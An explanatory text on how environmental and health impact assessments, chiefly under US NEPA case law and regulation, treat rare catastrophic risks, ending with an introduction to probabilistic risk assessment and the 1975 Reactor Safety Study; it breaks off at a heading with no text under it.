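# How impact assessments of technology treat unlikely health catastrophes

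## What an impact assessment does, and where rare disasters can drop out

An impact assessment is a written study of how a proposed project, rule or technology is likely to affect people and their surroundings. Governments ask for one before they license a power station, fund a laboratory or issue a regulation. Some companies now write something similar before they release an AI model. Much of the modern practice goes back to an American statute, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* recounts that President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970.

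NEPA requires federal agencies to publish a detailed environmental impact statement (EIS) before any major action that would significantly affect the human environment. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a 1989 U.S. Supreme Court ruling about a ski resort, lists what an EIS must cover: the action's effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources.

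Other kinds of assessment developed alongside the environmental one. A health impact assessment estimates how a plan would change illness, injury and death in a population, and which groups would gain or lose. A technology assessment covers a whole technology instead of a single site, often for a legislature. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995. In a regulatory analysis, an agency compares the costs and benefits of a proposed rule, in money where possible. In an AI impact assessment, the newest kind, a developer, buyer or public body describes what an AI system is for, whom it affects and how it could hurt them.

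All of them have trouble with catastrophic health risk, a small chance of an event that would kill or seriously harm a very large number of people. The methods suit effects that will probably happen, such as noise, traffic or a known quantity of soot. A disaster that will probably never happen can drop out of the study at almost any stage, often for a reason that seems sensible at the time.

### The steps of an assessment

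Impact assessments follow much the same stages everywhere. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Voluntary Guidelines on Biodiversity-Inclusive Environmental Impact Assessment* list screening, scoping, assessing impacts and developing alternatives, writing a report, reviewing it, making a decision, and then monitoring.

Screening determines whether a proposal needs an assessment and, according to the *EIA Training Resource Manual* (2002), at what level of detail. In the United States, an agency can begin with a shorter study, the environmental assessment (EA). If the agency concludes from the EA that the effects will not be significant, it issues a "finding of no significant impact" and does not write the full EIS (Aagaard, *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA*, 2012).

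How an assessment treats a rare disaster therefore depends heavily on what counts as "significant". Tsuda's 2021 law-review article, *Administrative Bulkheads*, finds that the courts have gradually moved towards a rule of thumb. The agency multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability, adds up the products and considers whether the total, known as the expected harm, is significant. Judge Bazelon of the federal appeals court in Washington stated the rule most clearly in a 1982 case about spent nuclear fuel.

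Under this rule, an agency can treat a harm of any size as insignificant if it is unlikely enough. When the Department of Transportation wrote a rule for moving radioactive material on highways, it estimated that an accident serious enough to cause early deaths would happen about once in a thousand years, and a catastrophic accident in a city once in 300 million years. It found no significant impact. The judges said they felt intuitively that trucking such material through American cities deserved careful study, but they upheld the finding. The Navy used similar reasoning when it upgraded a missile base in Washington state. Its studies put the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, a ten-thousandfold range. The court called the risk "infinitesimal" and did not pursue it further.

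A third case in Tsuda's survey is more closely related to disease. The Department of Energy approved a laboratory near San Francisco for work on biological weapons agents, based on an EA that concluded that even a catastrophic failure of the building could have no significant environmental impact. The appeals court agreed that opponents had raised substantial questions about that conclusion, but it deferred to the department's view that the probability was low, and sent back only the question of terrorism.

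An agency needs the probability of a disaster to decide whether the full study is worth doing, but a careful estimate of that probability would normally come from the full study. If the rough early estimate is a thousand times too low, no one later in the process is responsible for discovering the error.

Proposals that pass screening go on to scoping, which sets the list of effects that analysts will study. Under US law, an effect stays on the list only if it is reasonably foreseeable and the agency's decision is a close enough cause of it. In the 1980s the Air Force built a network of radio towers meant to keep working after a nuclear war. Opponents argued that the towers made such a war more likely. A court found this link too weak to require any discussion of the war's effects.

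Its second reason was that everyone knows the result would be catastrophic, so describing it would serve no purpose. It had already used this reason for the Warm Springs Dam in California, where the Army Corps of Engineers had left the dam's total failure out of its assessment. The argument is odd, because hardly anyone knows how many people live in the path of the water from a burst dam, or how many of them an alarm would save.

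The Supreme Court narrowed the list further in a case about an 88-mile railway for Utah crude oil. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) reprints the opinion's introduction, which describes an EIS of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court had rejected the EIS because it contained too little analysis of new drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports that the justices reversed that ruling 8–0. Under the decision, an agency need not study projects that are separate in time or place from the one before it. The case did not concern catastrophes, but the same reasoning would seem to let an agency leave out a disaster that begins in someone else's facility downstream.

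Even an effect that is on the list can be dropped or obscured during the analysis. In a 1975 case about a nuclear plant in North Carolina, the Atomic Energy Commission had left a breach of the reactor out of its EIS as too improbable, and the court agreed that some probabilities are too low to deserve attention. Coarse scales can also hide a rare disaster, without anyone deciding to exclude it. Many assessors place hazards on a grid of likelihood and severity. If the lowest band of likelihood is "less than once in a hundred years", a flood that comes every two centuries gets the same likelihood rating as a release that comes every million years. If the top band of severity is "ten or more deaths", ten deaths and a million deaths get the same severity rating.

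Aagaard also expects incentives to lead agencies to play down improbable harms and a project's opponents to dwell on them, so a reader may find two accounts of the same possible accident and no reliable estimate. He points to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima meltdowns as risks that people had dismissed as improbable.

If the earlier steps of an assessment leave out a scenario, the comparison of alternatives will leave it out too. For example, a laboratory might be built either in a city or in open country. Construction noise, waste and electricity use will be similar at both sites, and the city may well be better for commuting. The large difference could be the number of people nearby if a pathogen escapes. If the assessment has already dropped that scenario, the table of alternatives will show two nearly equal options, with a slight edge for the city.

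### Disclosure and decision

An agency may go ahead with a project even if its published study includes a disaster and gives an honest probability for it. NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action," the U.S. Supreme Court said in the ski resort case. The Forest Service thought that development might reduce the valley's mule deer herd by 15 percent, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than half. The Court said the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, provided it had properly studied and disclosed that loss.

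The point also applies to matters more serious than deer. Tsuda describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that a future waste repository, which did not yet exist, would leak nothing. The commission could not rule out a leak but had decided that the risk was worth taking. In 1983 the Supreme Court left that choice to the commission. In the railway opinion, the Court likewise called the statute "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", and told courts to defer heavily to agencies. Litigation has not weakened this reading. *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* counts eighteen NEPA cases decided by the Supreme Court, all of which the environmental plaintiffs lost.

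Other statutes can forbid actions whose effects NEPA only requires an agency to disclose. The Endangered Species Act, for example, requires agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. Disclosure can also influence a project, because neighbours, other agencies and members of Congress can read the study and object. Tsuda thinks this political opposition sometimes decides whether a project happens. Disclosure probably works best when the people at risk know who they are, which is true of residents around a reactor but mostly not of a pandemic's future victims.

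The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) sets a higher standard for impact assessments than US law does. Under its principles, an assessment should both inform decisions and result in appropriate levels of environmental protection and community well-being. But these are professional principles, and agencies have no legal duty to follow them.

Monitoring comes after the decision. *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles*, by Morrison-Saunders and Arts, treats it as one of five parts of follow-up, alongside evaluation, management, engagement and communication, and governance. Follow-up can show that a factory is noisier than its owners promised, but it is poorly suited to assessing the risk of very rare accidents. If a plant has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the probability of forty years without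 one is 99.6 percent. If the true chance is ten times higher, the probability is still 96 percent, so forty years without an accident barely help monitors tell which risk is the true one.

### Two projects with the same expected harm

Since experience will not settle the matter, the numbers have to come from analysis, and it helps to be strict about terms. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is over a stated period, usually a year. A consequence is the harm that follows if the event happens. With probabilities p and harms h for outcomes 1 to n:

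expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Aagaard cites the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved "risk" for chances that one can measure and "uncertainty" for those that one cannot. A rare disaster usually falls between the two, because analysts can estimate its probability but can't be confident in the estimate.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed describing a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. They extended the definition to cover uncertainty and completeness, since the list may lack a scenario nobody thought of. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution, likewise describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes, which gives far more information than the average alone.

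Project A kills exactly one person every year. Project B has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected harm of 1 death a year (1 × 1 for A and 0.000001 × 1,000,000 for B). An economist who prices each expected death at the same sum, the value of a statistical life, will count the same cost against both projects.

There is a decent case for treating A and B as equal. Every victim counts once, and a government that spends more to prevent B's expected death than A's will, on average, save fewer people for its money. But A and B differ in several ways that expected deaths don't measure.

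The most obvious is the spread of outcomes. A's yearly toll never varies, while B's has a standard deviation of about 1,000 deaths around an average of one. Over fifty years, A kills fifty people, while B has a 99.995 percent chance of killing nobody and a one in 20,000 chance of killing a million. The spread also matters when there are many such projects. If regulators approve a thousand independent Bs, each on its own merits, and all of them run for fifty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is close to 5 percent, a figure that need not appear in any of the thousand assessments.

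Mistakes are also easier to correct with A. Its operators see the first death, investigate it, and can change the design or close the plant. B may give no warning, and its first accident could kill a million people. If a pathogen escapes, it can't be recalled. An event of that size would also overwhelm hospitals and leave damage that a count of the immediate deaths misses.

Lack of experience seems the most serious difference, because it makes the estimate of expected harm itself unreliable. A few years of records will confirm A's figure, but B's one in a million comes from a model, and even modest doubt about the model can greatly raise the expected harm. Suppose B's analysts are 90 percent confident in the model but allow a 10 percent chance that the true figure is one in 10,000, which would mean 100 expected deaths a year. Their overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9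 deaths a year, almost eleven times A's.

Expected harm also does not show who gets hurt, and taking that into account can favour B. If A's victim always comes from a crew of a hundred workers, each of them faces a 1 percent chance of death every year, which most people would find intolerable. If B threatens a city of a million, each resident faces a chance of one in a million. But the workers may know the danger and be paid for it, while the city's residents may get nothing from B and never have agreed to the risk.

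The usefulness of an assessment for a project like B therefore depends on four questions. Does it examine the harm, or was the harm excluded at screening or scoping? Does it estimate the harm's probability and size, and how wrong both estimates could be? Does it compare the harm with that from the alternatives, including not going ahead? Is the result binding, or can the decision-maker proceed regardless?

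## When the law requires an unlikely disaster to be examined

From 1979 to 1986, the law required US agencies to describe the worst case whenever they could not find out how harmful a project might be. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office that NEPA created, set this requirement in rules it issued in November 1978. President Carter had ordered the Council in 1977 to write rules that would bind other agencies.

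### The worst-case rule and its replacement

The Federal Register (1986) reprints the original section on missing information. An agency had to disclose any gap it found in its knowledge of a significant harm. If the information was essential to choosing among alternatives, and the cost of getting it was not "exorbitant", the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it wanted to go ahead, its EIS had to include a worst-case analysis and some indication of how probable that case was.

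This duty applied no matter how unlikely the harm was. In 1983 the Council proposed guidance that would have required a harm to pass an initial threshold of likelihood before the duty applied. Critics replied that this would weaken the study of harms that are improbable and severe, and the Council withdrew the proposal. It then decided to rewrite the section. Of the 184 comments on its draft, 81 came from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups.

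The Council's main complaint was that worst-case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". In a 1985 passage that Tsuda quotes, it remarked that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'". The complaint was fair, because the 1978 rule didn't tell analysts where to stop. An analyst studying a dam burst could go on to assume that it happened at night, with the reservoir full and the warning sirens broken. But the rule also required a probability for the worst case, so readers could discount it to some extent. One commenter suspected that agencies did not want to admit what their favourite programmes could do. The Council answered that it considered worst-case analysis flawed but not impossible, and it promised that the new rule would offer reluctant agencies no "escape route".

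The new rule took effect on May 27, 1986. Agencies still had to disclose gaps in their information, and to fill them unless the cost was exorbitant. Where a gap remained, the agency had to state in the EIS that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the existing credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the harm with methods that scientists generally accept. The Council also defined "reasonably foreseeable" effects to include catastrophic ones of low probability, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis, and that the analysis was not pure conjecture and fell within the "rule of reason".

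The Council refused to define credible evidence narrowly. It expected agencies to use ordinary professional practices such as literature searches and peer review, and to report responsible opposing views. Under the rule of reason, which came from the courts, an agency need not discuss "remote and highly speculative consequences", but it cannot refuse to write an EIS merely because that would involve some forecasting. The Council took the quoted phrase from *Trout Unlimited v. Morton* (1974), a case about the Teton Dam in Idaho. The effects in dispute included second homes that might be built because of the reservoir. It was an unfortunate case to cite, because the dam burst in 1976 while the reservoir was filling for the first time, and eleven people died.

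The 1986 rule put more weight on evidence than on probability. A one-in-a-million accident could qualify for examination if engineers understood how it would happen, while a more likely one could be left out if nobody had studied it. This is a sensible way to exclude fantasies, but it works better for old technologies than for new ones. Reactor designers can cite decades of research on melting fuel, whereas the first people to worry about a new hazard may have little more than a plausible mechanism, which an agency could call conjecture.

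The Council also dropped the duty to weigh the project against the risk while writing the EIS, because it thought that weighing belonged to the later decision. It confirmed that the section applied only to a full EIS, as it had from the start, because it thought the analysis too sophisticated for an EA, which it wanted to keep to ten or fifteen pages. The rule about catastrophes therefore covered only projects that an agency had already found significant enough for the full study. The Department of Transportation had prepared only an EA for its rule on radioactive cargo, which the courts upheld in 1983 while the worst-case duty was still in force.

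In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a 1989 case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court accepted the 1986 rule as a permissible reading of NEPA and found that the statute does not always require a worst-case analysis. The Council on Environmental Quality had taken much the same view, describing the 1978 duty to prepare one as its own technique for meeting the goals of earlier case law. The explicit duty to examine improbable catastrophes therefore rested on a regulation.

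### What remains after the repeal

A broad rewrite of the rules in 2020, during President Trump's first term, kept the sentence about catastrophes. On January 20, 2025, at the start of his second term, he revoked President Carter's order. The Council concluded that it had no power to bind other agencies without the order, and it removed all its NEPA regulations, including the sentence about catastrophes, effective April 11, 2025.

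The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal on January 8, 2026. The Council had received about 108,000 submissions, some 90,000 of them form letters, and changed nothing in response. The regulations' legal weakness had been known since at least 1989, when the Council's chairman, Alan Hill, warned a Senate subcommittee that they rested solely on an executive order and asked Congress for a firmer basis.

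The Council repealed the rules on the ground that it lacked authority, and it expressly declined to reconsider the substance of its recent rules. The repeal therefore ended the duty to study improbable catastrophes along with all the other requirements, and nobody in 2025 had to argue that agencies should stop studying them.

Agencies must still obey the statute, which Congress amended in 2023. *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), a memorandum from the Council's chairman to other agencies, sets out the current text. An EIS must cover the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of an action, and an agency needs to write one only if the action has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect. Congress did not define "reasonably foreseeable". A court could still read it to include unlikely catastrophes, as the Council did for almost four decades,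 but no binding government-wide rule now requires that reading.

The duty to fill gaps is weaker too. Under the amended statute, an agency need not do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are "not unreasonable". The old test was whether the cost was exorbitant. The Council tried to soften that test in its 1985 draft, but restored the original after commenters objected that the high standard was meant to overcome agencies' reluctance to look for information. The difference could matter for rare disasters. A two-year study of how a pathogen might escape through a building's ventilation could well be expensive without being exorbitant, but an agency could more easily call it unreasonable, especially now that Congress has set deadlines and page limits for these documents.

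The rest depends on each agency's own procedures, which many departments rewrote in mid-2025. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* is a non-binding model for these procedures. It suggests that agencies judging the degree of an effect may consider short- and long-term effects, benefits and harms, public health and safety, economic effects, and quality of life. The list does not include probability or uncertainty, although under the Council's rules before 2020, agencies were to consider how far the possible effects were "highly uncertain or involve unique or unknown risks".

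An agency may write the 1986 sentence into its own procedures. Scarlett advises agencies to consider relying voluntarily on the old regulations for reviews that were already under way. But she also suggests that they may want to keep their procedures in handbooks, which they can update more quickly than codified regulations. The Department of the Interior (2026) has done this with most of its procedures. An agency can drop a promise to study catastrophes more easily from a handbook than from a regulation.

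The European Union has moved in the opposite direction. Directive 2014/52/EU amended the EU's law on environmental impact assessment to require assessments to cover the expected effects of a project's vulnerability to major accidents or disasters that are relevant to it. These include natural disasters such as floods and earthquakes, and the effects to be assessed include those on human health. The directive sets no minimum probability, although developers and authorities can still disagree widely about which risks are "relevant". It also lists accident risk among the criteria for screening, the stage at which the American rule did not apply. Because the duty is in legislation, no single official can remove it by revoking an order.

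### Causation

An agency that accepts it must study catastrophes may still argue that its actions would not cause a particular one. American courts handle this argument with "proximate cause", an idea from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. An act is a proximate cause if it is close enough to the harm to make the defendant answerable for it. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court applied a similar test under NEPA.

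The case followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was reopening the plant, and people living nearby said that the fear of another accident would damage their mental health. The NRC would not consider this, and the Court agreed, because NEPA requires a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the effect. It reasoned that a risk is by definition something that has not happened in the physical world. It also worried that agencies would spend their limited time and money trying to separate real psychological injury from dislike of a decision.

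The ruling excluded the effects of fearing an accident, which people suffer whether or not one occurs, but not the radiation injuries an accident would cause. If ten thousand people sleep badly for years because they fear an accident at a plant that never fails, they are certainly harmed, but an assessment can leave that harm out.

Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to disasters that would require a crime. In a 1984 case about plastic liquor bottles, glass manufacturers argued that the government should have studied the risk that a deranged person would inject poison through the plastic. The federal appeals court in Washington called the idea absurd. The poisoner would have had to get past food safety rules and criminal law, and the court did not think a risk had to be studied just because it was foreseeable.

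Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether NEPA requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study terrorist attacks. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the agency was licensing a spent-fuel storage facility at a Californian power plant and had decided that NEPA never requires such a study. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected that position. It could not see how an attack was "remote and speculative" when the government was spending so much to prevent one. Three years later, in a case from New Jersey, the Third Circuit let the NRC renew a reactor's licence without a new study of an attack from the air. It held that the responsibilities of Congress and other agencies for air security, together with the terrorists' own crime, broke the causal chain between the renewal and the harm from an attack. It also thought that an earlier study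 of many plants had covered sabotage adequately.

Tsuda points out a flaw in the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, which is that heavy government spending on security makes an attack less likely if the measures work. But the Third Circuit's approach seems worse suited to an assessment. Tort law assigns responsibility after someone is hurt, and there it can make sense to blame the terrorist and not the engineer. An assessment comes before the decision, when it is useful to ask whether a different design or site would save lives in an attack. A thicker wall around spent fuel, for example, protects people regardless of who would be to blame.

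Some limit of this kind is reasonable, because studying effects that an agency has no power to change will not improve its decision. In a 2004 case, the Supreme Court excused the Department of Transportation from studying the pollution from Mexican trucks entering the United States, because the president, not the department, had decided to let them in. The NRC, however, could have attached conditions to both licences.

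*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the railway case, gives agencies much more freedom to set the limits of their analysis. On Scarlett's reading, agencies need not analyse projects that are separate in time or place, that lie outside their regulatory authority, or that a third party would have to start. Judges must defer to an agency's choices about which effects to study and in how much detail. A defective EIS does not by itself decide a case, because the court must ultimately judge whether the agency's final decision was reasonable and reasonably explained.

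*NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) observes that nobody has ever used NEPA to overturn the substance of an agency's decision, so challengers have had to argue about the quality of the study. *Seven County* makes that argument harder to win. *Mothers for Peace* may still be good law, because *Seven County* was not about terrorism and an attack on a plant is not a separate project. But an agency that wants to leave sabotage or the theft of a pathogen out of its study is in a stronger position than it was in 2006.

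### Significance

A catastrophe that passes the causation test may still have too little expected harm to count as significant. The courts took some time to decide how to judge this when the probability is tiny. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), the case about a reactor breach, the court wrote that an event can be so improbable as to be "almost totally unworthy of consideration". Taken alone, that would let an agency end its analysis once it found a low enough probability, without considering how many people would die.

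In *City of New York v. Department of Transportation* (1983), the case about radioactive cargo, the court applied the expected-harm rule, so consequences counted again, at least in principle. But the department had reached its figure of one urban catastrophe in 300 million years without considering human error or sabotage. The court allowed this, saying that an agency needs "some latitude" over which remote risks it assesses. Human error and sabotage may be the most likely causes of such an accident, and leaving them out could easily matter more than any mistake in the rest of the calculation.

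The federal appeals court in Washington was stricter in *New York v. NRC* (2012). The NRC had found that a permanent store for nuclear waste would be ready by the time the country needed one, and that keeping spent fuel at power plants until then would have no significant impact. The court found that the agency had considered neither the probability nor the size of the harm from leaks in the pools that hold the fuel, and had relied on low probability alone in assessing fires. The agency had also not examined what would happen if the permanent store never opened, although it had treated that as a real possibility in its own analysis. The judges said that unless a risk is "remote and speculative", the agency must put "the weights on both sides of the scale".

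This rule is better than the one in *Carolina* because how much a probability matters depends on the consequence. A chance of one in 100,000 a year is negligible for a broken window but not for the loss of a city. But an agency can still avoid the rule by calling a risk remote and speculative, and the courts have not settled on a number for "remote". Tsuda describes the courts' use of expected harm as a rough heuristic.

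### Risks without a number

Agencies have sometimes gone further and argued that they may ignore a risk if they cannot quantify it. The argument has some appeal, because an analyst cannot calculate the expected harm without a probability. Requiring agencies to discuss every danger that nobody can quantify would also bring back the endless speculation that the Council complained about in the 1980s. In the 1989 *Limerick* case, the Third Circuit accepted that the NRC could leave out sabotage because its methods for assessing the risk were inadequate. Judge Scirica objected in dissent that the agency was treating "meaningful" as a synonym for "quantifiable".

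In *Mothers for Peace*, the Ninth Circuit held that an agency can analyse an event of low probability and high consequence without a precise probability, and that NEPA does not let an agency leave out a harm by calling it unquantifiable. This seems right. An agency that omits a harm because its probability is unknown is in effect treating that probability as zero, without evidence.

Even without a probability for an accident, an agency can estimate how many people it would hurt and whether another site or design would reduce that number. The agency can also calculate how probable the accident would have to be to count as significant. For example, if a release from a laboratory would kill 50,000 people, and the agency would regard one expected death a year as significant, then the release is significant if its annual probability is above one in 50,000. Analysts who could never defend an exact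 probability may still be confident that it is above or below that threshold. If they aren't, their uncertainty is a reason to do the full study.

An agency can't always use the lack of a probability as an excuse not to examine a disaster, but it doesn't always have to give one either. After losing in court in 2012, the NRC prepared a new EIS on the storage of spent fuel. Opponents objected that it still gave no probability that a permanent store would fail to open, but in 2016 the court upheld it because the agency could consider both likelihood and harm without a figure. A test like the one the Council wrote in 1986 limits speculation by requiring evidence that a harm could happen, but not its exact frequency. Unfortunately, that test belongs to the old regulations, and it was the part of them that dealt with this problem best.

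### Should agencies have the last word?

Tsuda criticizes the expected-harm rule because agencies almost never know the numbers required to apply it. They usually base probabilities on past frequencies, which are of little use for very rare events. The rule also does not account for uncertainty about the probability itself. For example, the Navy's range for the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation runs from one in 100 million to one in a trillion. If both ends are equally plausible, the average is about one in 200 million, and nearly all of it comes from the higher estimate. An agency that reported only the lower estimate would understate that average by a factor of about 5,000.

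Agencies also have a poor record with much easier forecasts. Tsuda cites a study of 225 impact statements from the 1970s, in which the population projections were wrong by more than 50 percent on average. Estimating accident frequencies takes a different skill, but there is little reason to expect agencies to do better at the harder task.

Tsuda proposes a "bulkhead rule", named after the walls that stop a leak in one part of a ship from flooding the rest. If a project could harm natural systems beyond its locality, the agency would always have to consider that harm and presume it significant. It would then have to write a full environmental impact statement unless it could rationally explain, in an environmental assessment, why the harm was not significant. Agencies would no longer need a precise probability to decide whether to examine a harm closely, and the extra work and publicity would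 push them towards smaller projects, whose failures they could survive and learn from. Tsuda admits that the rule would stop some beneficial projects and that disclosure might set off exaggerated fears.

The proposal suits climate change and ecological damage better than mass death. It defines "local" mainly by geography, so an accident that killed a million people in one city might count as a local effect, while a milder one that affected three states would not. The rule is about natural systems, so a disease that infected only humans would not fit it well. It would also leave out harms that depend on someone else's intervening act, so a laboratory would have to consider a leak caused by its own mistakes but apparently not the deliberate release of a stolen sample. These gaps seem fixable. A version for health could start from the number of people at risk, regardless of where they live.

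The opposing view is that agencies should decide case by case. According to Tsuda, Aagaard argues that no single method suits every kind of uncertainty, that information costs money, and that agencies know best which method fits which problem. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule add that at the edge of knowledge "rationality simply runs out", so a court may demand a fully reasoned choice where none exists. Supporters of this view often recommend adaptive management, in which an agency goes ahead, monitors the results and adjusts.

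Judges are no better than engineers at estimating how often a valve will fail, and the Ninth Circuit's inference from security spending shows how they can go wrong. For noise, traffic or fish stocks, adaptive management (trying something and adjusting it) is probably wiser than arguing for years over a forecast. But Tsuda objects that it offers little where the harm may be irreversible, as with an escaped pathogen. The incentive to play down improbable harms also weakens the case for deference in such cases.

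Other scholars would rather improve what agencies know. Michael Barsa and David Dana have proposed permits that an agency could cancel if the holder had concealed a risk during the review. Tsuda doubts that this would deter many companies, since the agency would first have to discover the risk it had missed. Holly Doremus has proposed outside review of agencies' analyses, which would bring in people with no stake in the project. This would not supply the missing accident data, but outsiders may be quicker to notice that a calculation leaves out sabotage.

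When Tsuda wrote in 2021, the simplest ways to adopt the bulkhead rule were for Congress to enact it or for the Council to issue it as a regulation. Tsuda also thought judges could find the rule in existing law, partly because tort law already demands more care where carelessness could kill many people at once. The Council now believes it has no power to issue such a regulation, and the Supreme Court has told judges to defer. Congress could still enact the rule, and an agency could adopt it for its own projects.

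## Estimating the probability of an accident that has rarely or never happened

In the 1950s, American officials estimated the probability of a rare disaster by asking experts. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that 3,400 people could die if a reactor lost its coolant and both its emergency cooling and its containment failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

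General Electric calculated the same answer in 1966. According to the physicist Suvrat Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014), the company expected a catastrophe only if three major subsystems failed, and expected each to fail about once in a hundred years. Multiplying the three one-in-a-hundred chances gives one in a million. This calculation is correct only if the three failures are independent.

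Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is now the standard way to estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has seen. It calculates the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of the smaller failures that lead to it. American engineers developed its tools for missiles and spacecraft, reactor engineers adopted them in the 1970s, and some researchers now propose them for AI systems.

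### How the method works

Analysts start with a list of initiating events, which could disrupt a plant's normal operation. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. To estimate the probability of reaching the end of a branch, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure along the branch.

Take an invented reactor with two initiating events. Suppose it loses its supply from the electricity grid once every ten years. Two diesel generators then have to start, and each fails one time in fifty. If both fail, a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam can cool the core until power returns, but this pump fails one time in twenty. Damage to the core requires all of these failures, so the analyst multiplies:

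0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000002 a year, or one in 500,000

The other initiating event is a burst cooling pipe, which happens once in a thousand years. The core survives if the emergency cooling system then works. There are too few records of the whole system failing, so the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose the system fails if both of its pumps fail, or if someone has left the valve on their shared water tank closed. Each pump fails 3 percent of the time, so both fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. The closed valve adds 0.0001, so the system fails one time in a thousand, and this branch gives 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 a year.

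The two branches add up to 0.000003 a year, or about one damaged core every 330,000 years. A real PRA has thousands of branches. In the National Academies' terms, a Level 1 analysis stops at core damage. Level 2 adds the size and timing of any radioactive release, and Level 3 adds the harm to people outside the plant.

Analysts give each input a range because none is known exactly. A computer draws a value from every range and calculates the probability of the accident, repeating this thousands of times. The analysts then report the spread of the results, usually from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the true failure rate of a generator could be anywhere from 1 to 4 percent, the chance of losing both generators ranges from 1 to 16 in 10,000, so a fourfold range for one generator becomes a sixteenfold range for the pair.

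The calculation so far assumes that the generators fail independently. Now suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and disables both generators and the steam pump. The flood can cause the accident without any other failure, so it adds 0.0001 a year to the probability. The total rises from 0.000003 to 0.000103, or about one in 9,700, 34 times as high. Buying generators that never broke down on their own would now lower the total by only 2 percent, because the flood would still disable them.

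Shared causes can also be ordinary, such as a bad batch of fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both generators. If one generator failure in ten has a cause that stops both machines, the chance of losing the pair rises from four in 10,000 to about 23 in 10,000. Analysts call these common-cause failures.

The Fukushima complex in Japan had thirteen backup generators. Raju supposes, for illustration, that each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year. If they failed independently, the probability of exactly twelve failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled twelve of them. A competent analyst would not treat generators on one shoreline as independent, and modern probabilistic risk assessments do include floods and earthquakes. But analysts still have to identify each shared cause and estimate how often it occurs, and records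 of very large tsunamis are poor.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The systematic use of PRA for nuclear plants began with the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which nuclear engineers usually call WASH-1400. The AEC commissioned the study in 1972, and the NRC inherited it. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took sixty people three years and cost about four million dollars. According to an NRC history, some AEC officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes.

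Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt, on average, once in every 20,000 years of operation. They expected the United States to have 100 reactors by about 1980, which meant a one in 200 chance of a melt somewhere in the country each year. They predicted that most melts would kill nobody. They used a computer to calculate the consequences of the others for 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and nearby population. The worst accident they reported would kill 3,300 people soon after exposure and had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year.

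The executive summary compared these numbers with more familiar dangers. The team found that an accident killing a thousand people among 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite killing a thousand people. For someone living near a plant, they put the annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car crash.

These comparisons counted only people who would die within about a year. At a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the team's tables give fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 cancer deaths a year, mostly over the following few decades. Thirty years at that rate would total about 5,000 deaths. The summary reported the cancers and noted, correctly, that they would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancer deaths the same population would normally suffer each year, but this does not affect how many people the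 accident would kill.

The team claimed its probabilities were right to within a factor of five in either direction. It conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but thought the list was unlikely to have left out one that mattered.

### The Lewis review

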